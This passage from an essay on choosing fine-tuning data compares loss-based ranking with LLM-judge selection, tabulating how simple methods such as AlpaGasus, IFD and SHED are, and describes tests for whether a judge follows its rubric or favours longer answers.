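"Rank by loss" is an incomplete instruction. The developer must decide whether to keep examples with high, middle or low loss, whether to score them with the model being trained or a smaller one, whether to warm up the scoring model first, and whether to average the loss over tokens or sum it. These choices allow 24 versions of the rule. The developer must also set the percentile cutoffs, such as where "middle" begins and ends.

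*PPL-Factory* describes perplexity as a simple signal, but the score it uses and the part of the ranking it keeps both depend on the task and the budget. Su and colleagues object that scores based on a single model's loss often work poorly with other models or subjects. Their remedy requires fine-tuning a reference model before selection, which makes it less simple than ranking by loss alone.

Selecting data with an LLM judge involves at least as many choices as selecting it by training loss. The developer must pick a model, a grading scale, a threshold and a way to break ties, and can word the prompt in many ways. A developer who keeps rewording the prompt until a benchmark score rises can overfit just as easily as one who keeps moving a loss cutoff.

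Liu and colleagues tried to measure simplicity more systematically. They ranked 12 methods by how many language models a developer must train to build the selector, how many steps the selection takes, and whether each method's researchers released their code. The table shows seven of these methods.

| Method | Models trained | Steps | Code released | Simplicity rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus | 0 | 2 | No | 1 |
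| SelectIT | 0 | 4 | Yes | 2 |
| IFD | 1 | 3 | Yes | 4 |
| LESS (gradients) | 1 | 4 | Yes | 5 |
| DEITA | 2 | 5 | Yes | 6 |
| Instruction-Mining | 129 | 4 | No | 8 |
| SHED | 500 | 3 | Yes | 8 |

By this measure, the judge is the simplest method of all, which reverses the third premise. AlpaGasus has two steps: ChatGPT grades the examples, and the developer keeps the best. IFD adds a step, because the developer first warms up the scoring model. A loss ranking without a warm-up would also need two steps and no training, so it would roughly tie with the judge. The count measures how much work a developer has to do, which is reasonable to care about, but it ignores the compute each step takes and the enormous effort that went into training ChatGPT.

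Instruction-Mining shows why the search behind a rule matters. Its final rule is a linear formula that uses features such as a text's coherence and naturalness to predict the loss a model would reach after training on it. The formula is easy to apply, but to find it the researchers fine-tuned 129 models, each on a different subset, and fitted the formula to their losses. SHED fine-tunes 500 models to estimate how much each cluster of examples contributes to performance. A developer who looked only at the final rule would miss most of the work and most of the opportunities for overfitting.

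### Rules that are simpler still

Even if loss ranking were simpler than an LLM judge and just as good, the argument for preferring the simpler rule would also support replacing loss ranking with something simpler still, such as choosing the longest responses or choosing at random. Choosing the longest responses needs no scoring model, and on some chat tests it matched or beat both loss-based and judge-based rules. Random choice needs no ranking, yet it often matched the difficulty scores that Pandia and colleagues tested and usually beat loss-based rules on large pools.

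Small drops in score can also add up. Suppose the judge's model scores 60.0, the loss-ranked model 59.2, the model trained on long responses 58.4 and the random one 57.6, and the developer ignores differences of less than a point. Each rule is then an acceptable replacement for the one before it, but the last model is 2.4 points worse than the first. To avoid this, the developer should compare every rule with the best one and take the simplest that scores within a point of it, which here is loss ranking.

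The argument therefore supports loss ranking only if it noticeably beats even simpler rules and a judge is not noticeably better. Some loss-based methods may beat the simpler rules. GRAPE, which picks the most familiar of several responses to the same instruction, clearly beat random choice. But Zhang and colleagues didn't compare it with a judge, so nobody knows whether a judge would do noticeably better.

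### What a written rubric adds

A supporter of judges can reply that these kinds of simplicity matter less than whether people can tell what a rule selects for. A judge works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. A hospital's rubric might require that answers be under 150 words, never suggest a dose, and send anyone with chest pain to emergency care. The hospital's doctors can read the criteria, object to one and have the developer change it. A loss cutoff of 1.4 doesn't express any of these criteria, and lowering it to 1.2 wouldn't make the policy on doses stricter.

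A loss can be hard to interpret even though it is a single number, because a high value can have several quite different causes. Dubova and colleagues point out that even a model with one parameter can produce patterns as complicated as the outline of an elephant, so having few parts is a poor guide to whether people can understand something.

This defence assumes that a judge follows its rubric, but it may not. Its grades may depend partly on the length, style or order of the answers. Liu and colleagues warn that prompts that produce reliable scores are hard to write, and that biases persist even in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then the leading models. A clear rubric can also make people overconfident. Dubova and colleagues cite an experiment in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a regression with only one variable and didn't notice their mistake. People who read a sensible list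 of criteria may likewise assume that they know how the judge will behave.

To test whether the judge applies the word limit in its rubric, developers can cut the limit from 150 to 50. If the grades of 120-word answers hardly change, the judge isn't applying it. To check for a bias towards length, they can add a redundant sentence to several hundred answers and have the judge grade both versions of each. If the judge had no preference, the padded version should get the higher grade in about half of the pairs with unequal grades. If it gets the higher grade in 120 of 200 such pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, and developers should reword the rubric or try another judge, then repeat the test on new answers.
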